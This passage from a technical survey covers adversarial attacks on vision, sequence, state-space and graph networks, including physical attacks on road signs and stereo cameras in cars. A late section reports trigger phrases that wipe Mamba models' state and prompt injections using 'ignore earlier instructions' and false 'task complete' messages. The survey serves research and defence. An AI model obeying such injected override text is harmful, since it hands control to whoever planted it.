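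Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the effect to the shape of the decision boundaries. They found the shortest path from each image to the boundary, and the directions of these paths lay mostly in a small subspace. A random direction from such a subspace, with 100 dimensions, fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of images, compared with 10% for a random direction in the full space. Weight sharing may contribute, since a filter reacts to the same texture in every picture. But all six networks tested were convolutional, so the experiment cannot isolate its effect.

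### One pixel, a rotation or a change of hue

A sparse attack can change a few pixels by any amount, instead of changing every pixel slightly. SparseFool, from 2018, starts with DeepFool's flat approximation of the boundary. It then changes the pixel value with the largest weight as far as the valid range allows, moves on to the next largest, and stops when it crosses the boundary.

In 2017, Su, Vargas and Sakurai showed that changing a single pixel can change a network's classification of an image. Each candidate in their search consisted of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. They started with 400 random candidates and created new ones by adding half the difference between two candidates to a third. They kept whichever of the old and new candidates did more to lower the correct class's probability or, in targeted attacks, to raise the target class's. The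 search needs the network's output probabilities but not its gradients. The attack worked on about 68% of the CIFAR-10 images they tested and 16% of the ImageNet images. Each pixel covers about 50 times less of an ImageNet image than of a CIFAR-10 image, so the attack matters mainly for very small images.

Other attacks move an image's content without altering it. If a sharp edge between black and white shifts by one pixel, the L∞ distance reaches its maximum of 1, although a person would notice nothing. An Lp budget therefore excludes changes that are harmless to people. In 2017 Engstrom and colleagues found that rotating and shifting a picture slightly was often enough to fool a classifier. Because the attacker had only an angle and two offsets to choose, trying a grid of combinations worked better than following the gradient. The result shows that pooling provides only limited tolerance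 to shifts in practice.

Xiao and colleagues gave every pixel its own small displacement in 2018:

x′(u, v) = x(u + Δu, v + Δv)

The attacker interpolates between neighbouring pixels, which makes the result differentiable, and penalises displacements that differ sharply from those next to them. In the same year, Hosseini and Poovendran instead shifted the hue and saturation of the whole image by random amounts and kept the brightness. This reduced a VGG-16 network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 5.7%, because the network had learned to rely on colours that people don't need to recognise objects.

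### Patches and expectation over transformation

A patch attack confines the change to one region but places no limit on it there:

x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ p

M is a mask with the value 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, p is the patch, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Brown and colleagues published the best-known example in 2017. They trained one patch on many images at random positions, sizes and angles, so that a printed copy would work in new scenes. Placing the printed patch on a table beside a banana changed VGG-16's classification from "banana" to "toaster". The patch doesn't need to be imperceptible, since a bystander may take it for decoration.

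Before this, it was uncertain whether any printed attack would survive a moving camera. Kurakin and colleagues had shown in 2016 that printed adversarial images could still fool a classifier when photographed with a phone, but they took the photos from straight ahead. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. At half a metre, their iterative attack cut the detection rate of YOLO, a fast object detector, from 65% to 29%. At 1.5 metres the attack made almost no difference, with YOLO detecting 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones. Lu, Sibai and colleagues concluded that a car approaching a sign would read it correctly in most frames.

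The detection rate for unaltered signs was already low at the longer distance, so an attack could reduce it only slightly. The attacks had also targeted one fixed view. In the same study, FGSM signs made for a classifier worked better from further away, where 7% were recognized, compared with 30% of unaltered signs. Lu and colleagues attributed this to the signs' coarser patterns, and asked whether anyone could build an example that works under most viewing conditions.

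Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, did so by including the viewing conditions in the optimisation. Their method, expectation over transformation, maximises

E_t[ log P(y* | t(x′)) ] − λ · E_t[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here t is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of lighting or camera noise, and y* is the target class. The first term rewards an input that the network assigns to the target on average over all transformations. The second penalises visible differences, which d measures in a colour space designed to match human perception, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. At each step the attacker averages the gradients over a batch of random transformations, as input-transformation attacks do to improve transfer. This averaging mostly cancels fine detail that helps the attack at one distance but hurts it at another.

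For a solid object, x is the colour pattern on its surface and t renders the object in a random pose. Once the pose is fixed, each rendered pixel is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the gradient passes through the rendering as it would through a linear layer. Athalye and colleagues also simulated errors in the printer's colours for their 3D-printed objects.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, used a similar average over transformations to attack road sign classifiers. They doubted that simulated transformations capture every physical effect, so they added real photographs of the sign taken from many positions. A mask kept the changes on the sign and gave them the shape of stickers, and a penalty discouraged colours that a printer cannot reproduce. To decide where to put the stickers, they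 first ran the attack over the whole sign with an L1 penalty, which concentrates the changes on the most sensitive spots.

| Object and target class | Network | Trial conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-printed turtle, "rifle" | Inception-v3 | 100 photos, varied viewpoints | 82% |
| 3D-printed baseball, "espresso" | Inception-v3 | 100 photos, varied viewpoints | 59% |
| Stop sign with stickers, "speed limit 45" | LISA-CNN | 15 positions, 1.5 to 12 m away, up to 60° | 100% |
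| The same sign | LISA-CNN | Video from a car at up to 20 mph | 84.8% |
| Stop sign with stickers, "speed limit 80" | GTSRB-CNN | The same 15 positions | 80% |
| The same sign | GTSRB-CNN | Video from a car at up to 20 mph | 87.5% |

Inception-v3 recognised the turtle in only two of the 100 photos and the baseball in ten. These results show that changes of viewpoint alone do not protect a classifier.

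The road-sign results are narrower than they look. LISA-CNN had three convolutional layers and distinguished 17 kinds of sign. Eykholt and colleagues also cropped each picture to the sign by hand before classifying it, whereas a car has to find the sign in the scene first. With partly random cropping, the attack produced its target label 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, though the networks still gave some wrong label 90% and 100% of the time, respectively.

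### Hiding objects and relabelling pixels

A detector such as YOLO or Faster R-CNN scores many candidate boxes, and several of them usually overlap the same object. To hide the object, an attacker has to push the scores of all these overlapping boxes below the detection threshold. Earlier, Lu and colleagues did this by driving every number in YOLO's output towards zero. In 2019 Thys and colleagues minimised the highest object-presence score of any box, and printed a patch that hid the person holding it from YOLOv2.

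Five months after their sceptical paper, three of its four authors, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), fooled both Faster R-CNN and YOLO in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. Some of their patterns also worked as physical objects. They had expected detectors to be harder to fool because a detector places its own box, and does so imprecisely, which should disrupt the pattern, and the perturbations did have to be large.

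Segmentation networks give every pixel a label, such as road or pedestrian, so an attacker can choose a complete false map of the scene. Metzen and colleagues removed pedestrians in 2017 by filling their outlines with the labels of the surrounding background and minimising

ω · Σ(hidden pixels) Lᵢ + (1 − ω) · Σ(other pixels) Lᵢ

Lᵢ is the loss at pixel i, measured against the false map. A weight ω close to 1 prioritizes removing the pedestrians, and the second term keeps the rest of the street as it was. Universal perturbations also removed pedestrians across many scenes. Nakka and Salzmann later altered the labels of moving objects by changing only distant background pixels. Networks that draw on more context were more vulnerable, as expected from their larger receptive fields.

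*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) reviews attacks on driving systems, so it covers the networks that earlier experimenters chose. Where the review names the detector that a camera attack targeted, it is YOLOv3 (2018) or Faster R-CNN (2015), both convolutional. One attack hides pedestrians from an infrared version of YOLOv3 with a pattern like a QR code. Another uses a single patch shape to evade both visible-light and infrared detectors. ShapeShifter used expectation over transformation to make Faster R-CNN classify stop signs as other objects.

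The review also covers newer targets. Some detectors combine images from several cameras into a map of the scene from above, and objects placed near a vehicle rather than on it can degrade their output. Other attacks create false obstacles in the data from laser scanners (LiDAR). Gupta and Passerone point out that merging camera and LiDAR data early may spread an error from one sensor into the shared representation, while merging only the final decisions makes it easier to compare the sensors.

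Several attacks in the review use light instead of print. In one experiment, a round mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the classifier identified it as an 80 km/h sign. Reflective patches are inconspicuous by day and take effect at night when lit by a car's own headlights. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) placed the pattern on the camera, so an attacker may not have to touch the scene.

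### Traffic signs and commercial cars

Most of these attacks succeeded against research models, but *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving. Wang, Xie and colleagues got a much less alarming result in the largest test since then, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). They used stickers designed using public surrogate models to try to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from four car models, all from best-selling brands in the United States.

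Of the 30 combinations of sign, attack, surrogate and car, 28 had no effect and the other two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. On research models, the reproduced attacks came close to the published success rates or exceeded them, so poor reproduction does not explain the difference.

Wang, Xie and colleagues think that the cars' memory explains much of the gap. Once these systems have detected a sign, they store its type and position until the car has passed it. A hiding attack therefore has to succeed at every moment when the system could detect the sign. If it succeeds 95% of the time at each of 20 independent moments, it hides the sign throughout with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. A false sign has to be detected only once, so a success rate of 5% at each moment gives a 64% chance overall. Successive video frames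 are not really independent, but this difference between the two goals remains. When the measurement accounted for memory, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from a published range of roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

This also helps reconcile the 2019 result with the newer one, because the same memory that defeats hiding could help an attack that makes the car misread one sign as another. The evidence supports the sceptics on stickers that hide signs from an unknown commercial car, but the two combinations that always worked mean that such cars can't be called safe in general.

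The gap also appears in attacks on surveillance AI. Paganini (2026), in *Project noRecognition*, reports on researchers who tested 31 million patterns, with promising results in simulation but significant gaps between simulation and real-world use.

### Misleading stereo cameras

Stereo cameras estimate distance by comparing two pictures taken side by side. An object appears slightly shifted between them, and the shift d (the disparity) gives its depth:

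Z = f · B/d

f is the focal length in pixels and B the distance between the cameras. For each small region of the left picture, the system looks for the shift with the lowest matching cost in the right one. *DepthVanish* (2025) describes how a pattern that repeats every s pixels interferes with this search. The cost is then nearly the same at d, d + s, d + 2s and so on, and the system may choose the wrong match. With f = 1,000 pixels and B = 0.3 m, an object 10 m away has a disparity of 30 pixels. If it carries stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, disparities of 20 and 40 fit almost equally well and correspond to 15 m and 7.5 m.

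In September 2026 a team led by the University of Florida turned this ambiguity into an attack that needs no gradients. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and how their makers calibrate them. They tested:

- two classical matching algorithms, BM and SGBM,
- three neural networks, PSMNet, MoCha-Stereo and UniMatch,
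- SGM-DDC, which combines stereo images with LiDAR, and
- two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435.

PSMNet is a convolutional network, while UniMatch uses transformer layers. The classical algorithms contain no neural network, so convolution cannot be the underlying cause of the problem.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an attack in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. On the ZED2, the attack made obstacles seem up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer. In a driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework. In simulation, the attack worked at speeds of up to 40 km/h.

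However, repetition alone does not always fool stereo depth estimation. In *DepthVanish*, a patch with a simple repeated pattern 7 m away was estimated to be 7.1 m away, and the paper then optimised the intervals within the pattern. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) identified three important properties of patches: repeated blocks, dense gaps and sharp edges. It tested such patches on a ground vehicle with cameras at the height of a typical SUV's. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covered an object with an optimised texture so that its estimated depth blended into the background, which led a complete driving system to miss obstacles.

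Existing defences did not stop the Florida attack. Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose a defence that uses the similarity scores from the matching process to detect and suppress false depths. It would be useful even without an attacker, because a striped fence can cause the same error.

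## Recurrent networks, where the input is a sequence

A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step of a sequence, much as a convolutional network applies the same filters at every position in an image. At step t it combines the new element xₜ with the hidden state hₜ₋₁, its memory of the earlier elements:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

In the simplest design, f is tanh(Whₜ₋₁ + Uxₜ + b), where W, U and b are learned and tanh maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. The state feeds back into itself, but backpropagation requires a chain without loops. Unrolling removes the loop by writing out a separate copy of f for each step. A 71-word review becomes a network of 71 layers that share their weights, with one word entering at each layer.

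### Gradients through time

Suppose a classifier gives its answer from the last state, h_T. The input gradient at an earlier step k is then

∂L/∂xₖ = ∂L/∂h_T · J_T · J_T₋₁ · … · Jₖ₊₁ · ∂hₖ/∂xₖ,  with Jₜ = ∂hₜ/∂hₜ₋₁

Each Jₜ is a Jacobian, a matrix of the rates at which each entry of the new state changes with each entry of the old one. The first word's gradient contains T − 1 of these matrices, and the last word's contains none. If each matrix multiplies the gradient's length by 0.9, about 0.5% of that length is left after 50 steps. If the factor is 1.1, the gradient becomes about 117 times as long.

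Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked out when this happens. They studied training, but the same product of Jacobians governs the input gradient. Let γ be the steepest slope of the nonlinear function, which is 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the sigmoid. If W stretches every vector by a factor of less than 1/γ, the gradient vanishes exponentially with distance. It can explode only if W stretches some vectors by a factor of more than 1/γ, and even then it may not.

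When gradients vanish, an attack is strongest near the end of the sequence, so an attacker who can change only a few elements should change late ones. When gradients explode, a tiny early change has the most time to grow, though the linear estimate soon fails because tanh limits how far the state can move. Early steps can still be vulnerable when gradients vanish. Pascanu and colleagues describe how the state can settle towards an attractor, a resting point that it reaches from anywhere nearby. A small early change then fades, but a large one may push the state towards a different attractor.

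How much an early word affects the output also depends on the network's design. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), the target of most attacks described here, has a memory cell that can keep its contents almost unchanged over many steps. Some classifiers also average the states from all steps before classifying the input, which gives even the first word a short path to the output.

### The first attacks on text

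*Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) attacked an averaging LSTM of this kind, which labelled film reviews as positive or negative. The network represented each word by an embedding, a list of 128 numbers. For a given word, the attack computed whether to raise or lower each number to weaken the current label. It then searched a dictionary of 10,000 words for the replacement that would change the numbers in the most similar pattern of increases and decreases. It replaced words in this way until the label changed.

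The attack reversed the network's label for all 2,000 reviews, replacing an average of 9.18 words in reviews that averaged 71.06 words. The network had been trained on these same reviews and classified them perfectly, but its accuracy on new reviews was only 78.21%, so the nine-word average may not hold for unfamiliar text. In one review, replacing the opening "I" of "I wouldn't rent this one" with "Excellent" was enough to reverse the label. The altered sentence is ungrammatical, but readers would still not take it for praise.

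A second experiment used artificial sequences of numbers, with an output at every step. To change one output without changing the others, the attack altered the inputs for which that output had a large derivative and the others had small ones. Papernot and colleagues showed this on an example but did not measure a success rate.

### From a gradient to a different word

Only the embeddings of real words are allowed, so Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, tried optimising the embeddings freely and replacing each with the nearest real word at the end. This failed on all 100 sentences they gave to a summarisation network, because the nearest word was often too far from the optimised point to have the same effect.

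It works better to estimate the effect of each possible swap. Let e_a be the embedding of the current token, e_b that of a candidate, and ∇L the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. The linear estimate behind FGSM then gives

L(e_b) ≈ L(e_a) + (e_b − e_a) · ∇L

The last term is the estimated gain from the swap. Suppose the gradient is (0.5, −1) and the current token is (1, 0). A candidate at (0, −1) differs from the current token by (−1, −1), so its estimated gain is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. A candidate at (1, −2) differs by (0, −2), so its estimated gain is 2.0, and the attacker would choose it.

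The estimate is reliable only near e_a, but word embeddings lie far apart, and the error grows roughly with the square of the jump's length. If the loss curves downward along the second jump, reducing the estimated change by 0.6 times the squared length, the true change is 2.0 − 0.6 × 2² = −0.4, and the swap helps the model. Attackers therefore usually run the network on the few best candidates and keep one that actually raises the loss. The same problem arises when attackers add or delete edges in a graph.

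*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) applies the estimate to single characters. It represents each character as a one-hot vector, so the estimated gain from a swap is the difference between two entries of the gradient. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 13,800 possible swaps, and one forward and one backward pass are enough to score them all. HotFlip treats an insertion or deletion as a series of swaps, since the rest of the word shifts by one place. To combine several changes, it uses a beam search, which keeps the most promising altered texts at each step and computes a new gradient for each.

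HotFlip attacked a news classifier that used convolutions to build word representations from characters, then processed them with an LSTM. With character swaps alone, it fooled the classifier on 98.16% of the texts. When Ebrahimi and colleagues also allowed insertions and deletions and required a confidence of at least 0.5 in the wrong answer, the attack changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. Training the classifier on HotFlip's examples reduced the attack's success rate only to 69.32%. The changes hardly affected people, whose median accuracy fell from 87.49% to 85.71%.

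Character-level networks are easy to fool in this way because the network can represent a misspelling much as it represents an unrelated word. After a change from "local" to "loral", the nearest words in the network's representation included "moral" and "coral". Fooling a network by swapping whole words was much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues required the new word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech as the original, and excluded function words such as "the". Against a convolutional sentiment classifier, they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the sentences it had classified correctly.

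### Synonyms that change the meaning

Later word-replacement attacks had far higher reported success rates and needed only queries to the model. GeneticAttack, from 2018, keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly combines the most promising ones. TextFooler, from 2019, ranks words by their importance to the model's answer and replaces them in that order with supposed synonyms. The original experiments tested both attacks on LSTMs.

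Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people how far they agreed that altered texts kept their original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average rating was 3.28 for TextFooler's texts and 2.70 for GeneticAttack's, both well below the 4 that would count as agreement. In one review, a "romantic ride" became a "sappy motorbike". A grammar checker found new errors in 38% of the altered texts.

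Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but required closer synonyms, sentences closer in meaning to the originals, and correct grammar, using the human ratings to set the thresholds. The success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. So most of the reported successes were not adversarial examples in the strict sense, because the edits may have changed the correct answer as well as the model's. Looser rules also explained TextFooler's apparent advantage over GeneticAttack, whose search worked better when both attacks followed the same rules.

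The threat model determines how strict the rules should be. A student trying to get past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar. Someone distributing an illegal PDF may not care if readers notice the changes, because the readers want the document anyway.

### Translations and summaries

A translation network has no single label to change. In the models that Cheng and colleagues attacked, one LSTM reads the source sentence and another writes the output word by word. Seq2Sick pursues two goals. The first is an output that differs from the original at every position. If sₜ is the original output word at position t and zₜ(y) the logit of word y there, the attack minimises

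Σₜ max( zₜ(sₜ) − max_y≠sₜ zₜ(y), −κ )

This is the logit margin from Carlini and Wagner's image attack, summed over the output. The second goal is to make chosen keywords appear anywhere in the output. For each keyword, the attack finds the position where the keyword's logit is closest to the highest logit and raises it there. It skips positions that already hold another keyword, so that it doesn't try to put two keywords in the same place.

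To keep most input words unchanged, Seq2Sick adds the penalty Σᵢ‖δᵢ‖₂, where δᵢ is the change to word i's embedding. This penalty tends to set many δᵢ to exactly zero, unlike a penalty on the squared length. The attack also maps the changed embeddings back to real words after every step instead of only at the end.

| Goal | Summaries: success | Words changed (of 30.1) | English to German: success | Words changed (of 11.5) |
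|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different at every position | 86.0% | 2.17 | 89.4% | 3.5 |
| One keyword | 99.8% | 2.04 | 100.0% | 1.8 |
| Two keywords | 96.5% | 4.96 | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| Three keywords | 43.0% | 8.86 | 69.6% | 5.3 |

The summaries are of news text from the Gigaword collection. For the translations, 3.5 changed words are almost a third of the sentence, and the results can be nonsense. For example, "A child is splashing in the water" became "A children is unionists in the water". Cheng and colleagues argue that the meaning usually survived, because a sentiment classifier gave a different result for only 2.2% of the altered sentences. This test is weak because two sentences on different subjects can easily have the same sentiment. To get the keywords "police arrest" into a summary about food shortages in North Korea, the attack inserted "detectives" and "apprehended" into the source,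 so a summary that mentions police and an arrest is partly correct.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that these models are harder to attack than image classifiers because their input is discrete and their possible outputs are almost unlimited. An attack on speech recognition suggests that the discrete input matters more.

### Speech that transcribes as something else

A speech recogniser can also produce an almost unlimited number of outputs, but its input is a sound wave that an attacker can change by tiny amounts. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, which divides a recording into 50 frames per second and passes them through an LSTM. For each frame, the network outputs a probability for every letter, the space and a special blank symbol.

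The network's training loss, called connectionist temporal classification (CTC), deals with the fact that nobody has marked which letter belongs to which frame. To turn a string of symbols into text, the system merges repeated symbols and then removes the blanks. Writing the blank as "–", the string "aab––b" becomes "abb". The probability of a phrase is the sum over all the strings that reduce to it. Suppose a recording has two frames, and in each the network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and the blank 0.3. Three strings reduce to the phrase "a":

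P("a") = P(aa) + P(a–) + P(–a) = 0.36 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.72

The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of this sum, here 0.33. It has a gradient for every audio sample, so the attacker can minimise

‖δ‖₂² + c · CTC(x + δ, target phrase)

with a cap on the loudest sample of δ. Whenever the attack succeeds, the attacker lowers the cap and continues.

Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings and chose ten wrong transcriptions for each. All 1,000 attacks produced the target phrase exactly. The perturbation was on average 31 decibels quieter than the recording, which corresponds to a peak about 2.8% as high. They compare this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. A second loss, which stops making a letter more likely once it is the most likely one in its frame, lowered the perturbation to 38 decibels below the recording. Those examples reliably fool only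 a decoder that picks the most likely symbol in each frame, not one that compares several candidate strings. Perturbations 20 decibels below the recording made music transcribe as speech, and perturbations more than 45 decibels below it made speech transcribe as silence.

A single FGSM step could make the network transcribe audio incorrectly, but could not make it produce a chosen phrase. The loss fell at first and then levelled off, which Carlini and Wagner attribute to the audio preprocessing and the many LSTM steps. The linear explanation of adversarial examples therefore fits this network less well than image classifiers. However, a target phrase constrains every frame at once, which is a much stricter requirement than producing any wrong label.

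The attack needed full access to the network and about an hour of computing per example, or a few minutes each when ten ran together. The examples stopped working when a loudspeaker played them to a microphone. Later in 2018, Yakura and Sakuma made examples for short phrases that still worked after being played and recorded, by including the effects of playback and recording in the optimisation.

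### Streams with an unknown future

An attacker who edits a stored recording sees all of it. One who tampers with a live sensor can change only the current value: the past has already entered the network's state, and the future has not arrived. Joe, Shin and Hamm (2022), in *Online Evasion Attacks on Recurrent Models*, deal with this by predicting the future. At each time step their attack:

1. predicts the next K inputs with a second recurrent network, trained on examples of similar streams,
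2. runs PGD on the current and predicted inputs together, to bring the outputs at all these steps close to the attacker's targets,
3. applies only the perturbation for the current input, and
4. discards the rest and starts again when the next input arrives.

Across six datasets, the attack was on average 98% as successful as a hypothetical attacker who could see the whole future. When the task was to predict hospital deaths from hourly records, the attack produced the attacker's chosen label at 85% of the time steps, compared with 52% for a greedy attack, which considers only the current output.

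When Joe and colleagues replaced the predicted future inputs with randomly chosen earlier ones, the attack was still 93% as successful. Most of its advantage over the greedy attack therefore seems to come from planning how the network's memory will carry the perturbation forward, rather than from predicting inputs accurately.

The attacker can also choose when the error appears. One version of the attack confines the error to a set period, and another makes it as sudden as possible. In a steering task, the second version roughly doubled the gap between the largest error and the average one. But on the hardware used, the steering attack was too slow for a moving car, because each step took 0.25 seconds and a camera delivers a new frame about every 0.03 seconds. The hospital attack needed 0.03 seconds per step and had an hour for each. However, it assumed that an attacker could alter all 76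 entries in a patient's record each hour by up to 15% of their range, and the experiment did not test whether such records would look plausible to a doctor.

### Inputs that waste computation

A recurrent translator runs once for every word it writes, so the amount of computation it needs depends on the input. Sponge examples, which Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2020, are inputs that exploit this to use up time and energy. They need not cause a wrong answer, so they are not adversarial examples in the sense used here. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* explains that two inputs of the same size can require very different amounts of computation. For example, a string of rare characters may split into many more tokens than ordinary text of the same length, and a longer output adds further steps. Some chips also save energy by skipping calculations with zeros, and an attacker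 can reduce this saving by keeping more of the network's units active.

*Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), which studies similar attacks on spiking networks, reports that the original attack increased language models' energy use and delay roughly 30-fold under white-box access. In a black-box test, one input raised the response time of a commercial translation service from about a millisecond to several seconds. Searching for such inputs is slow because it typically relies on genetic algorithms and because, as *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) notes, the target takes longer to answer as the attack improves. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) moved the attack into training. An attacker who controls a few of the model's updates can make the model waste energy on every input, which almost cancels the benefit of the specialised chips.

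### Mamba and the limits of a fixed-size state

Most large language models are transformers, which can look back at every earlier token, at a cost that grows with the length of the text. State-space models such as Mamba, from 2023, return to a recurrent state of fixed size. Their update is linear in the old state:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ,  yₜ = Cₜhₜ

In Mamba, Aₜ is a diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1. It depends on the current token, so the model can forget a different amount at each step. Multiplying a change in one state by Aₜ gives the resulting change in the next, so a gradient passed along the state can vanish but not explode.

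Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, proved that a token's influence on later outputs decays exponentially with distance in a state space layer. If the largest entry in the layer's transition matrix is always 0.99, less than 1% of the influence remains after 500 tokens. They tested the effect on CIFAR-10 photographs, each of which the models read as a sequence of 1,024 pixels before giving a class. H3 and RWKV are related recurrent designs.

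| Model | Accuracy without noise | Noise on the last 32 pixels | Noise on the first 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 67.4% | 12.6% | 65.8% |
| RWKV | 47.4% | 15.0% | 46.6% |
| H3 | 65.4% | 56.9% | 65.4% |
| Transformer | 58.0% | 53.5% | 44.7% |

The last 32 pixels are the image's bottom row, which usually reveals little about the object. Noise there still reduced Mamba's accuracy almost to the 10% expected from guessing. The noise was random, so an optimised perturbation could presumably be smaller and have the same effect. H3 lost much less accuracy, so the size of the effect depends on more than the decay. Wang, Cai and colleagues infer that harmful instructions at the end of a prompt could override a language model's system prompt at the beginning, but their attack experiments used only images.

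In January 2026, *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester) described an attack on Mamba's state that uses a short trigger phrase to make the model forget the text it has read. The trigger's tokens should make the entries of Aₜ small, so that the old state shrinks at each step, and the last token should add a large new contribution. If every token kept at most 30% of the old state, six tokens would leave less than 0.1%. A search through random tokens found a six-token trigger after which the state in Mamba's first block was almost the same with or without the preceding text (cosine similarity 0.997).

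In the test, each model received a scientific abstract, then a trigger, then six other abstracts, and finally true-or-false questions about the first one. The seven triggers were phrases anyone could write, such as instructions to ignore the earlier text or a false report that a task was complete. The triggers lowered Mamba's average score by 62% on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That percentage exaggerates the effect, because Mamba had answered only 61.5% of the questions correctly to begin with. Five triggers lowered its accuracy by 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points, and the other two had no significant effect.

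A harmless message saying that the text was safe and would be kept lowered the score by 5.4 points, compared with 7.5 for a version announcing its deletion, so the model was not simply obeying an order to forget. SmolLM3, a transformer of similar size, kept a nearly perfect score under every trigger. However, it had been trained to follow instructions, and no equivalent Mamba model was available for a fair comparison.

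Evidence for larger models is less clear. The seven phrases did not affect Jamba, a model with 52 billion parameters that combines Mamba layers with some attention layers. An optimised trigger reduced Jamba's score to zero, but the trigger contained the end-of-document marker. The same trigger also worked against Pythia, a pure transformer, so the drop in Jamba's score does not demonstrate a weakness of the recurrent state.

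Le Mercier and colleagues instead use prompt injection, in which text supplied to a model contains an attacker's instructions. They added a combination of trigger phrases before the injected instruction, including one telling the model to ignore earlier instructions and one falsely reporting that a task was complete. The combination raised the success rate from 49.0% to 74.3% on Jamba and from 40.3% to 51.0% on a Llama transformer with 8 billion parameters, but lowered it from 27.2% to 16.5% on one with 70 billion. The phrase about ignoring earlier instructions caused that drop. The false report alone multiplied the success rate by 1.46 on both Jamba and the larger Llama, which suggests that much of the effect does not depend on a recurrent state.

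Mamba-2 resisted most of the original phrases better than its predecessor, Mamba, but a targeted search found others that reduced its score to zero. Researchers have built detectors for such triggers, including *SpectralGuard* (2026). Much less is known about xLSTM, a descendant of the LSTM that *xLSTM 7B* (2025) scaled up to a seven-billion-parameter language model. Wang, Cai and colleagues list it among the designs whose memory decays with distance, but published attacks have mostly targeted Mamba, so it is not yet known whether a short phrase can also overwrite xLSTM's state.

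## Graph neural networks, where the attacker rewires the data

A recurrent network carries information along a sequence, and a graph neural network carries it along edges. For a single node v with features hᵥ, the graph convolution introduced earlier becomes

hᵥ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = σ( Σᵤ hᵤ⁽ˡ⁾W⁽ˡ⁾ / √(dᵥdᵤ) )

The sum runs over v itself and its neighbours, dᵥ is the number of v's neighbours plus one, and all nodes share the weights W⁽ˡ⁾. This exchange between neighbours is called message passing. After two layers, a node's output depends on every node within two steps of it.

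Most attacks change edges, for example by adding fake friendships in a social network, and their budget is the number of edges the attacker may change. An attacker can also change node features or inject new nodes, such as forged accounts, and link them to existing ones.

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) distinguishes direct attacks, which change the target node's own features and edges, from influencer attacks, in which the attacker controls only other nodes. A fraudster who has hijacked a few accounts could use an influencer attack to change the prediction for an account they do not control.

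### What one edge can do

Suppose a network averages a node's score with its neighbours' scores and labels the node by the sign of the result. A node with a score of 1 has two neighbours with scores of 1 and −0.5, so the average is 1.5/3 = 0.5 and the label is positive. If the attacker adds an edge between this node and one with a score of −2.5, the average falls to (1.5 − 2.5)/4 = −0.25 and the label becomes negative.

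If the node has 20 neighbours and the 21 scores also average 0.5, the same edge lowers the average only to 8/22, or about 0.36. The attacker would need five such edges to flip the label. Nodes with few links are therefore easier to attack. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) found that the number of changes needed to make a network misclassify a chosen node is usually proportional to the node's number of links.

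An influencer attack is weaker because averaging dilutes it. In the case with two neighbours, lowering one neighbour's score by 1 lowers the target's average by 1/3, so the attacker has to lower that score by more than 1.5. A real graph convolutional network divides by √(dᵥdᵤ), which gives a new neighbour more weight if it has few links.

### Nettack

Zügner and colleagues' attack, Nettack, aims at one node at a time:

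1. Train a surrogate without the nonlinear function σ. Its two layers then collapse into softmax(Â²XW), where X holds the node features and Â the factors 1/√(dᵥdᵤ).
2. List all the edge and feature changes that the constraints allow.
3. For each one, calculate how far it would raise the strongest wrong class above the original class at the target node.
4. Make the best change, and repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.
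5. Train the real network on the altered graph.

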